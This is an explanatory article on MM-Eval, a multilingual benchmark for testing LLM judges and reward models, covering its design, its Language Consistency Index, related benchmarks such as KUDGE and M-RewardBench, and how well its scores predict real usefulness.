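# MM-Eval: a multilingual benchmark for testing LLM judges and reward models

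## Testing the models that grade other models

MM-Eval is a public test set that measures how reliably AI models grade other AI models' answers in languages other than English. Guijin Son, Dongkeun Yoon and eight colleagues released it in October 2024 and revised the paper in March 2025. Its main part has 4,981 pairs of answers in 18 languages, with the better answer in each pair labelled in advance. A grading model gets a pair right when it ranks the better answer higher. A separate part repeats the same material in 122 languages to check whether a grader's scores are consistent across languages.

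Large language models (LLMs) are the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their output is hard to grade. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but two good answers may share few words, as Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. Human graders can recognize good answers that are worded differently, but paying them to read everything is too expensive. Developers therefore give much of the grading to an evaluator, an LLM that grades other models' answers.

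### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the question, one or two answers and often a list of criteria, and the judge typically writes feedback before it gives a score or names the better answer. A reward model returns only a number. Developers usually make one by copying a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and training it on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes another model, have marked the one they prefer.

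Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set out the usual training recipe. It ties the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the formula gives A a probability of about 82%. Training lowers log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better))) over all the pairs, which pushes the better answer's score up relative to the worse one's. This quantity depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. This kind of training therefore does not by itself ensure that a score of 2.0 means the same thing across questions or languages.

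Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that turns a raw text generator into a usable assistant, adjusts the model to raise the score it gets from a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists two further uses for reward models: filtering training data and choosing among answers when a model is already in service. Systems commonly choose by best-of-N, which means generating N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. LLM judges also rank models on public leaderboards. An evaluator that misranks Swahili answers can therefore degrade the Swahili training data, train a model to give worse Swahili answers, and then score that model highly.

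### Checking an evaluator against known answers

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator on answers whose ranking is already known. For example, an item might ask for 17 times 6, with 102 labeled as the chosen (better) response and 112 as the rejected one. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if 102 gets the higher score and a loss if 112 does. An LLM judge can receive both answers at once and pick one, which the tester compares with the label. An evaluator that ranks 164 of 200 such pairs correctly has a pairwise accuracy of 82%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

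Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024, and it became the standard English test in this format. It has 2,985 items on chat, safety and reasoning, and they chose many of them so that the label has a checkable reason. In the coding items, for instance, the chosen response is a correct program and the rejected one contains a bug. The highest-ranked open model in their paper scored 89.0 overall. RewardBench 2, released in 2025, mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

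Pairwise accuracy has limits even in English. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model that scores highest on a benchmark is not always the best choice for training. Results can drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained are built on different base models. Another limit matters more across languages: an evaluator can rank every pair correctly while giving all Thai answers lower scores than their English equivalents. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, reports systematic differences of this kind, large enough that a fixed cut-off score accepts very different shares of answers depending on the language.

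### Does skill at grading English carry over?

By 2024, developers were using evaluators in many languages but had tested them mainly in English. MM-Eval was meant to test them in more languages. But relying mainly on English tests was not obviously wrong, and some of the best evidence for it came from Son's own earlier work. In September 2024, a month before MM-Eval, Son and colleagues released KUDGE, a test of evaluators in Korean and English.

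The team wrote 90 instructions, mostly about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen people graded the answers from 1 to 5, with two people grading each answer. The team used these grades to build 2,506 items in which an evaluator must score a single answer, and 818 pairs in which the chosen response had a grade above 3 and the rejected one a grade of 2 or less. On the pairs, the LLM judges Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, leading commercial models of that year, reached 89.1% and 87.8% accuracy. FsfairX, a small reward model whose preference data was all in English, reached 90.2%.

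Skill at grading English also predicted skill at grading Korean better than knowledge of Korean did. In the version of *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* under review for ICLR 2025, RewardBench scores accounted for 81% of the variation between models in Korean pairwise accuracy, while scores on KMMLU, a Korean knowledge test, accounted for 65%. After the team adjusted for model size, RewardBench scores still had a statistically significant link to the Korean results, but a composite of Korean-language benchmarks did not.

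Training a model as a judge also appeared to help. Prometheus 2, an open judge that its developers tuned mainly on English, scored 46% on single answers, while its base models scored 20% and 23%. Part of the gain over the smaller base model came from better formatting, since that model failed to give a verdict in the required format 64% of the time and Prometheus 2 failed 8% of the time. The comparison is clearer for the larger version, because the tuned and untuned models failed about equally often.

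It is less certain how far this applies beyond Korean pairs of clearly unequal quality, because KUDGE covers only one language besides English and deliberately leaves out pairs of similar quality. The team also planted false statements in 54 good Korean answers. When grading the answers singly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each caught only nine of them. When shown the false answer next to the original, both judges picked the original about two times in three, while two reward models did so 43% and 39% of the time, which on 54 pairs is no better than guessing. Judges also made unusual errors on answers containing stray non-Korean characters.

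Later work on more languages is less encouraging than the headline result from Korean. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu ran five judges on five tasks in 25 languages and measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages. The average agreement was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the Korean result, because a judge can do respectably in each language and still change its verdict on many items when the language changes.

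### Why MM-Eval is not a translation of RewardBench

Translating RewardBench would be the easiest way to test evaluators in more languages. MM-Eval does not do this because of concerns about errors and coverage.

Translation can break the label. The team's example comes from a community project that was machine-translating RewardBench at the time. The original item contains a line of Python that picks out, from a list of strings, those containing a given fragment:

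`return [x for x in strings if substring in x]`

In the Korean version the line became:

`return [x에서 x를 x에서 하위 문자열로 입력 x]`

The translation system treated the Python keywords "for", "in" and "if" as English prose, so the Korean line will not run. The label on a coding item depends on one program working and the other having a bug, so if translation breaks both programs, the item no longer has a better answer.

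Careful checking could repair such lines, but it would not add what the English original lacks. Words that rhyme in English seldom rhyme in Spanish, so an item on rhyme or homophones (words that sound alike) has to be built from each language's own words. English test sets also have little reason to include unwanted language mixing, where a model answering in Basque, for example, slips into words from another language, and a faithful translation of fluent English text will not produce it. MM-Eval therefore has one set of pairs on rhyme, homophones and alphabetical order, and another on language mixing. It also takes its chat pairs from conversations that people held in the language being tested.

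MM-Eval still relies partly on translation. Its mathematics questions come from MGSM, which was translated from English, and the team used Google Translate on the harmful requests in its safety pairs. Together these account for more than half of the 4,981 pairs, even without counting the English ones. But the team avoided translating finished pairs as a whole. For mathematics, for example, a model wrote new answers to each translated question, and the team sorted them by whether they reached the right result.

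### M-RewardBench, the translated alternative

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) took the other approach in the same month. It extends RewardBench to 23 languages, with about 2,870 pairs in each, and adds 800 pairs on judging translations between English and either German or Chinese. Shayekh Bin Islam worked on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. The dataset that MM-Eval cites for its Python example has the same name as the M-RewardBench release, so the broken line very likely comes from an early version of M-RewardBench.

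The translations came from Google Translate. Reviewers then removed items with several errors or with content that only makes sense in English. They removed 116 of RewardBench's 2,985 items, nearly all of them chat items. One of the removed prompts was a request for two rhymes for "moon". The review thus removed the kind of material that was meant to be written from scratch for MM-Eval. Only one of the 1,431 reasoning items was removed, so nearly all the coding pairs stayed.

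To check the labels, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish gave their own preferences on a sample. They agreed with the benchmark's labels 80% to 87% of the time before the clean-up and 94% to 98% afterwards. Part of that rise was unrelated to translation, because Gureja and colleagues also went back to annotators who had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, and settled the labels with them. Evaluators did 1–3% better on Google's translations than on those of NLLB, a weaker open translation model, so translation quality does affect the scores. The team did not test whether human translations would change the ranking.

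M-RewardBench has the advantage of using the same items in every language, so a difference between an evaluator's Turkish and Portuguese scores cannot come from different questions, although it can still come from a worse translation. On average, LLM judges scored 3% lower than they did in English, and reward models more than 8% lower. Evaluators' scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.92. This may mean that grading skill carries over, as KUDGE suggested, or that a translated test mostly measures what its English original measured, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. Gureja and colleagues published the work at the ACL conference in July 2025.

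### Versions and languages of MM-Eval

The October 2024 version of the MM-Eval paper calls the 122-language set "Language Resource", and the March 2025 revision renames it "Language Consistency". The evaluators tested in both versions date from 2024 or earlier, well before Anugraha (2026), in *mR3*, and others released judges trained for many languages. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, lists *MM-Eval* for 2026 without naming a track, so the paper could belong to the main conference or a workshop.

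MM-Eval sorts its 18 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use as training text. Languages that make up 0.1% of the archive or less count as low-resource.

| Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese | 2,569 |
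| Medium | above 0.1%, up to 1% | Arabic, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Thai | 1,459 |
| Low | 0.1% or less | Basque, Galician, Swahili, Telugu | 953 |

The pairs fall into five core subsets, none of which covers all 18 languages. Reasoning covers 11 languages, Safety ten, Chat and Language Hallucination (the pairs on language mixing) seven each, and Linguistics six. No language appears in all five subsets, and Chat has no low-resource languages. An evaluator's overall accuracies in different languages may therefore not be directly comparable. For example, Telugu has only reasoning pairs, which test mathematics, while Galician has only linguistics and safety pairs, which test rhymes and refusals. Some languages also have few pairs in a subset. Catalan has 40 chat pairs, so a single pair changes its chat score by 2.5 points.

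## Whether scores stay consistent across 122 languages

High pairwise accuracy can hide unequal scoring across languages. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gives a good English answer 4.8 and a bad one 1.2, but gives their exact Amharic translations 3.1 and 2.9. The judge ranks both pairs correctly, but a developer who keeps only answers scoring 4 or above would keep the good English answer and discard its Amharic translation. MM-Eval includes the Language Consistency subset to expose such differences.

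### The same reading tests in every language

The material comes from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset introduced in *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It contains 900 multiple-choice questions on 488 passages, with human translations in 122 language variants that span 29 scripts and 27 language families.

The evaluator grades these reading tests as pieces of writing rather than answering them. The prompt is a request for an example of a multiple-choice reading test in a given language, and both responses are such tests. The chosen response is a real Belebele item, while the rejected response combines parts of unrelated items. In the example in *MM-Eval*, the chosen response has a passage on early walking, a question about when a species may first have walked on two legs, and four dates to choose from. The rejected response has a passage about courier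 companies, a question about who began a period of colonization, and "Photographing wildflowers" as the supposedly correct answer.

The team used 50 items per language and shuffled the parts the same way in each, so the Thai rejected response has the same mismatched parts as the English one. They made the task easy on purpose, so any evaluator that can read the language should tell the two responses apart. A smaller difference between their scores in one language therefore suggests trouble with the language rather than with the task. However, the subset reveals little about how evaluators treat subtler flaws.

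### The Language Consistency Index

The Language Consistency Index (LCI), called the Language Discrimination Index in 2024, summarizes how even an evaluator's scores are. For each language, the gap g is the mean score of the chosen responses minus the mean score of the rejected ones. The index divides each gap by the largest gap in any language and averages the results over all N languages:

LCI = (1/N) × (g₁/g_max + g₂/g_max + … + g_N/g_max)

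If the gaps in three languages are 4, 2 and 1, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the LCI is 0.58. Equal gaps give an LCI of 1.0. Because the formula uses ratios, it can compare a judge that scores from 1 to 5 with a reward model whose scores have no fixed range.

Some invented cases show what a high or low value can mean:

| Gap between good and bad responses | LCI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points in all 122 languages | 1.00 |
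| 2 points in 121 languages, none in the last | 0.99 |
| 2 points in 121 languages, 4 in the last | 0.50 |

The first evaluator performs equally well in every language but barely separates good responses from bad. The second fails completely in one language, but its LCI barely drops. The third does better than the second in one language and equally well in the others, yet its LCI is half as high because the index scales each language against the evaluator's best one. The LCI therefore needs to be read alongside the gaps.

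Chance can also lower the index. Each language has only 50 items, so chance has probably inflated the largest of the 122 measured gaps. If a perfectly even evaluator had a true gap of 2 points in every language, and its measured gaps varied around that with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest would be about 2.5 and the index would be about 0.8.

The LCI also doesn't reflect the level of the scores. If an evaluator adds one point to every Swahili response, the gap between good and bad Swahili responses stays the same, and so does the index. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a measure that would detect the extra point. It compares the score of a response in the prompt's language with the scores of its translations, and consistency falls exponentially as the difference grows. However, the prompt stays in its original language, so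 a reward model might reasonably mark down a Swahili reply to a Chinese question, and the measure would count this as inconsistency.

### How evaluators scored

In the October 2024 version of *MM-Eval*, GPT-4 had an index of 0.85, the open judge Prometheus 2 8x7B had 0.59, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had 0.56. In the March 2025 version, proprietary judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. The index adds information beyond accuracy, since GPT-4 and the Skywork model differed widely on it in the 2024 version but were about equally accurate on the core subsets, at 74.6% and 75.8%.

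Some of the difference between them may come from their scales. Under the standard training formula for reward models, a gap of 5 points implies a 99.3% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response, and a gap of 10 points implies 99.995%. A reward model with a gap of 10 in English and 5 in every other language would therefore have an LCI of about 0.5, even though its scores imply near-certainty in every language. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can never have a gap above 4, which limits how far the gap in its best language can exceed the others. But Prometheus 2 also scores from 1 to 5 and its LCI was only 0.59, so scale cannot explain all of the difference.

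### Middle scores and invented feedback

For all three of these evaluators, the gap between the scores of good and bad responses tends to narrow as languages become rarer in Common Crawl, because good responses score lower on average and bad ones score higher.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator gives many middling scores. The team instructed Prometheus 2 to write its feedback in English whatever the language of the response, and found that the feedback often described content that was not there. When the passage on early walking was in English, Prometheus 2 called the question clear and relevant and gave the test a 5. It gave the same test in Malayalam a 1, writing that the passage was about world population growth and that the question concerned the battery life of a device called a "Spreechie". Some of the original did get through, since the feedback mentions *Homo erectus*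 and the number seven.

The opposite error occurred in Amharic. Prometheus 2 gave the mismatched courier test a 1 in English, explaining that the passage and question were unrelated. It gave the same test a 5 in Amharic, where its explanation described a passage on library services and a relevant question about cultural activities.

Errors like these alone can produce middling averages. Suppose a judge gives good responses a 5 and bad ones a 1, but misreads 30% of the responses and gives those the opposite score. Its averages are 3.8 for good responses and 2.2 for bad ones, so the gap falls from 4 points to 1.6, although the judge never gives a 3. A developer looking only at the averages might think the judge was being cautious. The team does not report how often such misreadings occurred. Reward models write no feedback, so it is less clear why their gaps narrow.

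### Do evaluators over-score low-resource languages?

Other researchers have described the problem more simply, as scores that are too high. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, lists overestimated performance in low-resource languages among the main problems with LLM judges. Fairly little research supports such statements. Of 650 papers mentioning LLM judges in a large archive of language research, the survey found only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings.

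Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's scores with over 20,000 human judgments in English and eight other languages. On the quality measures, scored from 0 to 2, GPT-4 usually gave a 2, even when the human graders disagreed or scored the text lower. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or 1 in the 26% of cases where graders disagreed. It also matched the majority of graders less well in Japanese (a weighted F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in English (0.97). The graders' agreement with each other was 0.91 in Japanese and 0.98 in English.

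These results show that GPT-4 was more lenient than people, but they are weak evidence about low-resource languages. The least-resourced languages in the study were Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Czech, all well above MM-Eval's 0.1% threshold. The texts also differed between languages. Most were good, so a judge that gave every text a 2 would have agreed with people most of the time.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compares languages more directly, using four LLM judges and four reward models to score 400 responses from RewardBench and M-RewardBench in each of 23 languages, with the same content in every language. The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models scored English lowest, and their scores rose as a language's share of Common Crawl fell (a rank correlation of −0.81). With a single cut-off at the median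 score, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

One safety example is the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", and the rejected response accepts its premise. A Skywork reward model correctly ranked the rejected response below the chosen one in both English and Ukrainian. But the model scored that response at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the common cut-off. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also gave higher scores in lower-resource languages.

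This conflicts little with the finding that good responses lose points in low-resource languages, because an appendix shows that Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected responses, partly because the chosen ones bunch near the top of the scale. MM-Eval also found higher scores for bad responses in these languages. The 2026 study gives no average scores for good responses, so it cannot show whether they rise or fall. It measures the level of scores, while the LCI measures the gap between scores for good and bad responses, and an evaluator can be uneven across languages in both.

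The range of languages also differs. Zhou and colleagues cover 23 languages and class them all as high- or mid-resource, so their "lower-resource" group includes Greek and Hebrew but no language with as little training data as Amharic. They say professional human translators did the translations, but M-RewardBench consists of machine translations that people reviewed, so some of the shift could come from the translations.

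There are also signs of narrowing gaps in the 2026 data. If an evaluator only added a fixed bonus in each language, the bonus would cancel within each pair and accuracy would be the same across languages. But on chat pairs, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, and a Skywork model's fell from 99% to 74%, though a third model lost only one point.

Zhou and colleagues also found that reward models gave higher scores to responses in languages whose text the models predicted less accurately. An evaluator that falls back on a default score when it is uncertain would score bad responses too high and good ones too low, which would fit both papers' results. Neither team tested this directly, and language still affected the scores after Zhou and colleagues controlled for uncertainty.

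The evidence on good responses is more limited. Fu and Liu had judges grade only correct answers, so every "incorrect" verdict was too harsh. The judges' verdicts agreed least with their English verdicts in languages such as Telugu. This could mean that good answers lose points in those languages, but agreement alone does not show which language the judges graded more harshly.

Low kappa values can also make judges look more erratic than they are, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct reading-comprehension answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages differed on about 4% of answers. Inconsistency is a bigger problem in mathematics, where the same calculation gives about 20% for GPT-4o.

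### Reducing the inconsistency

Zhou and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts each language's average deviation from all its scores. For reward models, this cut the average difference in pass rates between the most and least favored languages from 33 percentage points to 12. The correction shifts the scores of good and bad responses by the same amount, so it would not change the gaps or the LCI. The developer also has to know which language a text is in. When the team put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a language-identification tool labeled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate under the English cut-off rose from 50% to 75%.

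Asking the judge to reconsider can improve its verdicts. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a judge translate each item into several languages and grade every version. If the verdicts conflicted, the judge received them with its stated reasons and graded the item again, for up to three rounds. On a causal-reasoning test, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Kappa rose from about 0.18 to 0.27 for both, so much inconsistency remained. Fu and Lu report accuracy alongside kappa because a judge can be consistently wrong, and the LCI should be reported with accuracy for the same reason.

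## What the rankings predict and how developers use the benchmark

A high MM-Eval score matters mainly if it means that an evaluator will do better in real use. *MM-Eval* reports one test of this, using olympiad mathematics problems in many languages from a set called MCLM-IMO. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote 32 answers to each problem. Five reward models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then each picked the answer it scored highest. The paper compares the success of these picks with the reward models' results on three benchmarks.

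MM-Eval results correlated strongly with success. Differences in those results accounted for about 85% of the variation in success (R² = 0.848), and chance alone would produce so strong a link less than 3% of the time (p = 0.0265). Results on RewardBench and its translated counterpart, M-RewardBench, had almost no correlation with success.

### How much the check can show

An R² of 0.848 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, but with only five models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. A benchmark also needs a correlation of about 0.88 to reach statistical significance with so few models, so a moderately useful one would usually miss that threshold. Gureja and colleagues found that MM-Eval and M-RewardBench scores agree closely across a wider range of evaluators. Both findings can be true, because two benchmarks can both separate strong evaluators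 from weak ones and still rank five similar ones differently.

The check also covers only mathematics, the subject of one of MM-Eval's own subsets, though that overlap may not explain the result. The paper's main results include five reward models of about the right size, presumably the same ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest total, at 76.2, and the others score between 64.6 and 69.2. Skywork's lead comes from the Safety subset, which tests whether evaluators prefer refusals to harmful answers. Without Safety it would fall to third place, and on the Reasoning subset it scores 74.6, behind FsfairX at 78.3. If the team used total scores, the correlation partly reflects a skill with no obvious connection to olympiad problems.

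### Using judges to train a model

In the study that introduced the mR3 judges, Anugraha compared mR3-Qwen3-14B with a larger judge, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, as sources of training preferences. The two scored almost the same on M-RewardBench (89.2 for mR3 and 89.0 for Nemotron), but mR3 scored higher on MM-Eval (86.1 to 76.3). Anugraha then used each judge's preferences to train a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better answer in each pair.

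| Test of the trained model | Before training | Trained with Nemotron | Trained with mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, 38 languages | 40.2% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| AIME 2024 competition problems, 55 languages | 60.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Regional and general knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| Open-ended requests, 23 languages (win rate) | 39.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% |

The judge with the higher MM-Eval score produced the better model on mathematics and knowledge, but not on open-ended requests. The difference on open-ended requests is small but probably not due to chance, since the 95% intervals do not overlap. It also depends on the judgment of GPT-4.1-mini, which compared the models' answers with its own.

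A breakdown of MM-Eval scores in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may explain the mixed result. Nemotron scored only 38% on the Reasoning pairs, while mR3-Qwen3-8B, a smaller version of the mR3 judge, scored 87%. The two were within about three points of each other on every other subset. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, but its total for Nemotron matches Anugraha's.

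If the breakdown is right, nearly all of mR3's lead on MM-Eval comes from mathematics, so it is unsurprising that the lead did not carry over to open-ended requests. The Nemotron score is also suspiciously low. Guessing would give 50%, and the same model scored 96% on M-RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The model may have failed to give usable verdicts on many MM-Eval items.

### Using judges to pick open-ended answers

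Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, tested judges on best-of-N with open-ended requests. M-Prometheus is a family of open judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two of its developers, Dongkeun Yoon and Seungone Kim, also worked on MM-Eval. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 30 candidate answers to each request, with 500 requests each in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge scored the candidates one at a time, and the team kept the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Another model then graded the selected answers, and the team converted the results into an expected win rate over Qwen2.5-3B's ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% means the judge's choices brought no improvement.

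| Judge | MM-Eval | Win rate of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hercule 7B | 49.2 | 64.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.9 | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68.2 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7 | 66.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3 | 64.4% |

Hercule is no better than guessing on MM-Eval, yet it improved the answers far more than Qwen2.5-14B did. This is partly because Hercule's developers trained it to score single answers, as the selection task required, and not to compare two. Its MM-Eval score is therefore a poor measure of how well it grades. Qwen2.5-14B had no special training as a judge. If it gave many candidates the same score, ties would have been broken at random and most of its choices would have been random too, though Pombal and colleagues do not test this explanation.

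M-Prometheus 14B is another exception. It beat the 7B version by almost eight points on MM-Eval but selected slightly worse answers. Across the ten open judges in the study's main comparison, the correlation between MM-Eval score and win rate is about 0.1, or about 0.5 without Hercule. For M-RewardBench, the correlation is close to zero with or without Hercule. This weakly supports the MM-Eval team's finding that their benchmark predicts usefulness better than a translated one. But with only nine or ten judges, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance.

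### Native or translated training data

Developers also use MM-Eval to decide how to train a judge. Pombal and colleagues asked whether to translate existing English training data or create new data in each language. The new data, which they call "native," was written directly in each language by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, not by native speakers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the English data used to train Prometheus 2, then repeated the training with different data added.

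| Training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4% |
| Plus translated data, three languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5% |
| Plus native data, three languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7% |
| Plus native data, five languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 66.1% |
| Plus examples of grading translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 59.7% |

Developers choosing between native and translated training data would decide differently depending on the benchmark. Native data scored two points higher on MM-Eval, while translated data scored 1.4 points higher on M-RewardBench, possibly because training on translated data prepares a judge for translated test items. Pombal and colleagues suggest something similar about Hercule, whose developers found translated data helpful but tested on translated material. The best-of-N results favor native data, as MM-Eval does.

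On MM-Eval, however, the judge trained on native data in three languages scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on English alone. That difference is well within sampling error, which is about 1.3 points in either direction for a score near 65%. The MM-Eval results are better evidence that translated data did some harm than that native data helped much. In the best-of-N test, by contrast, both native and translated data were clearly better than English alone, which a developer relying on MM-Eval would have missed.

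The last row shows the opposite problem. Adding examples of grading translations raised the MM-Eval score by almost three points, more than any other addition, but the judge then selected slightly worse answers. Most of the gain came from Language Hallucination, the subset on unwanted language mixing, where accuracy in Bengali rose from 77% to 89%. This helps a developer who wants to filter out mixed-language text, but the total score does not show that the gain came mostly from one subset.

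### Choosing a base model and a prompt language

Evidence so far suggests that starting from a model built for many languages does not produce a better multilingual judge. Pombal and colleagues gave four base models the same English training as judges. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6 on MM-Eval, ahead of EuroLLM-9B (62.6) and Aya-Expanse-8B (59.0), although the original training data for those two models contained relatively more non-English text. Mistral-7B came last at 54.3.

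These models differ in more than their languages, and Qwen2.5-7B may just be a stronger model, so the comparison does not show that multilingual pretraining is useless. The choice of base model mattered much less in the best-of-N test, where all four judges had win rates between 60.5% and 63.2%, and EuroLLM did best.

Later results suggest that good training can close much of the gap between weak and strong base models. Anugraha applied the mR3 training to several models with about 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 58.8 to 81.9 on MM-Eval, while Qwen3-14B rose from 84.3 to 86.1.

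Anugraha also compared three ways of prompting: instructions and reasoning both in English, instructions in the answer's language with reasoning in English, and both in the answer's language. Using English for both gave the best average results across the study's benchmarks, and translating only the instructions did almost as well. Reasoning in the answer's language was less accurate but improved most with training. Trained models reasoning in that language did better than untrained models reasoning in English.

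Developers may still have good reasons to accept the lower accuracy. Several of the native speakers who reviewed the mR3 judges preferred explanations in their own language. On a scale from 1 to 3, the reviewers rated the factual correctness of mR3's non-English reasoning at 2.78 on average, compared with 2.06 for the untrained Qwen3 model. A developer who needs only a verdict might therefore use English, but one who wants local staff to check the judge's reasoning might choose their language instead.

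### Scores since the original paper

Published scores have risen considerably since March 2025, when the highest total in the MM-Eval paper was 76.2.

| Evaluator | MM-Eval score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | *MM-Eval*, March 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | Pombal and colleagues, 2025 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3 | Pombal and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | Anugraha, 2026 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 86.1 | Anugraha, 2026 |
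| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 | Zhang and colleagues, March 2026 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | Zhang and colleagues, March 2026 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge DIBJudge on the mR3 data with a method meant to reduce bias towards translated text. They report a score of 85.3 for mR3-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, so the method seems to add about two points. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers in the table, because the papers calculate their totals differently.

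The original total is the plain average of the five subset scores. Pombal and colleagues instead calculate one accuracy for each language, pooling all of its pairs, and then average the 18 languages. This changes how much each subset counts:

| Subset | Weight when averaging by subset | Weight when averaging by language |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20% | 39% |
| Language Hallucination | 20% | 22% |
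| Safety | 20% | 20% |
| Linguistics | 20% | 10% |
| Chat | 20% | 9% |

Averaging by language combines scores for different skills, though it may seem fairer to small languages. In the original results, GPT-4o scored 89.6% in Telugu, which has only mathematics pairs, and 71.0% in English across the pooled pairs from four subsets. The English score is lower mainly because GPT-4o got only 41% of the safety pairs right.

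In the original results, the two methods give GPT-4o similar averages, 69.9 by subset and about 70.6 by language. The difference can be larger for an evaluator that is much better at mathematics than at chat, or the reverse.

It is less clear how the 2026 papers calculated their scores. The main text of the mR3 paper gives no formula, but its table copies the Prometheus and M-Prometheus scores from Pombal and colleagues, so at least those rows are averages by language. Zhang and colleagues say they average by language, but their totals for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash equal the plain averages of the subset scores. DIBJudge's 87.5 matches neither its subset average (88.4) nor its language average (86.9). Zhang and colleagues also report 58.2% for GPT-4o in Telugu, 31 points below the original result on what should be the same 222 mathematics pairs.

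Prompts may affect scores even more than the averaging method does. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 68.2 in the M-Prometheus study and 78.0 in the mR3 study, a much larger gap than averaging is likely to produce. The mR3 prompts include grading criteria suited to the task type. In one sample prompt, safety comes first and the judge must check whether a response refuses harmful requests. This could raise scores considerably on the Safety pairs, where many evaluators in the original paper preferred the harmful answer. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may therefore come from clearer instructions.

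### Reporting a result

Because of these differences, a single MM-Eval total is hard to interpret. A more useful report gives the accuracy and number of pairs for each subset in each language, the exact prompt, and how any total was averaged. Readers can then compare languages within a subset and find the results closest to their own use. A developer who wants a judge for Swahili mathematics answers needs the accuracy on the 215 Swahili reasoning pairs, and the Swahili safety score is of little help. Scores based on few pairs also need a margin of error. With about 90 safety pairs per language, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

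A report for developers who plan to keep only answers above a fixed score should also include the Language Consistency Index and the average scores in each language. The M-Prometheus, mR3 and DIBJudge studies used only the core subsets, so they do not give this index. M-Prometheus can score single answers from 1 to 5, so its developers could have measured the index.
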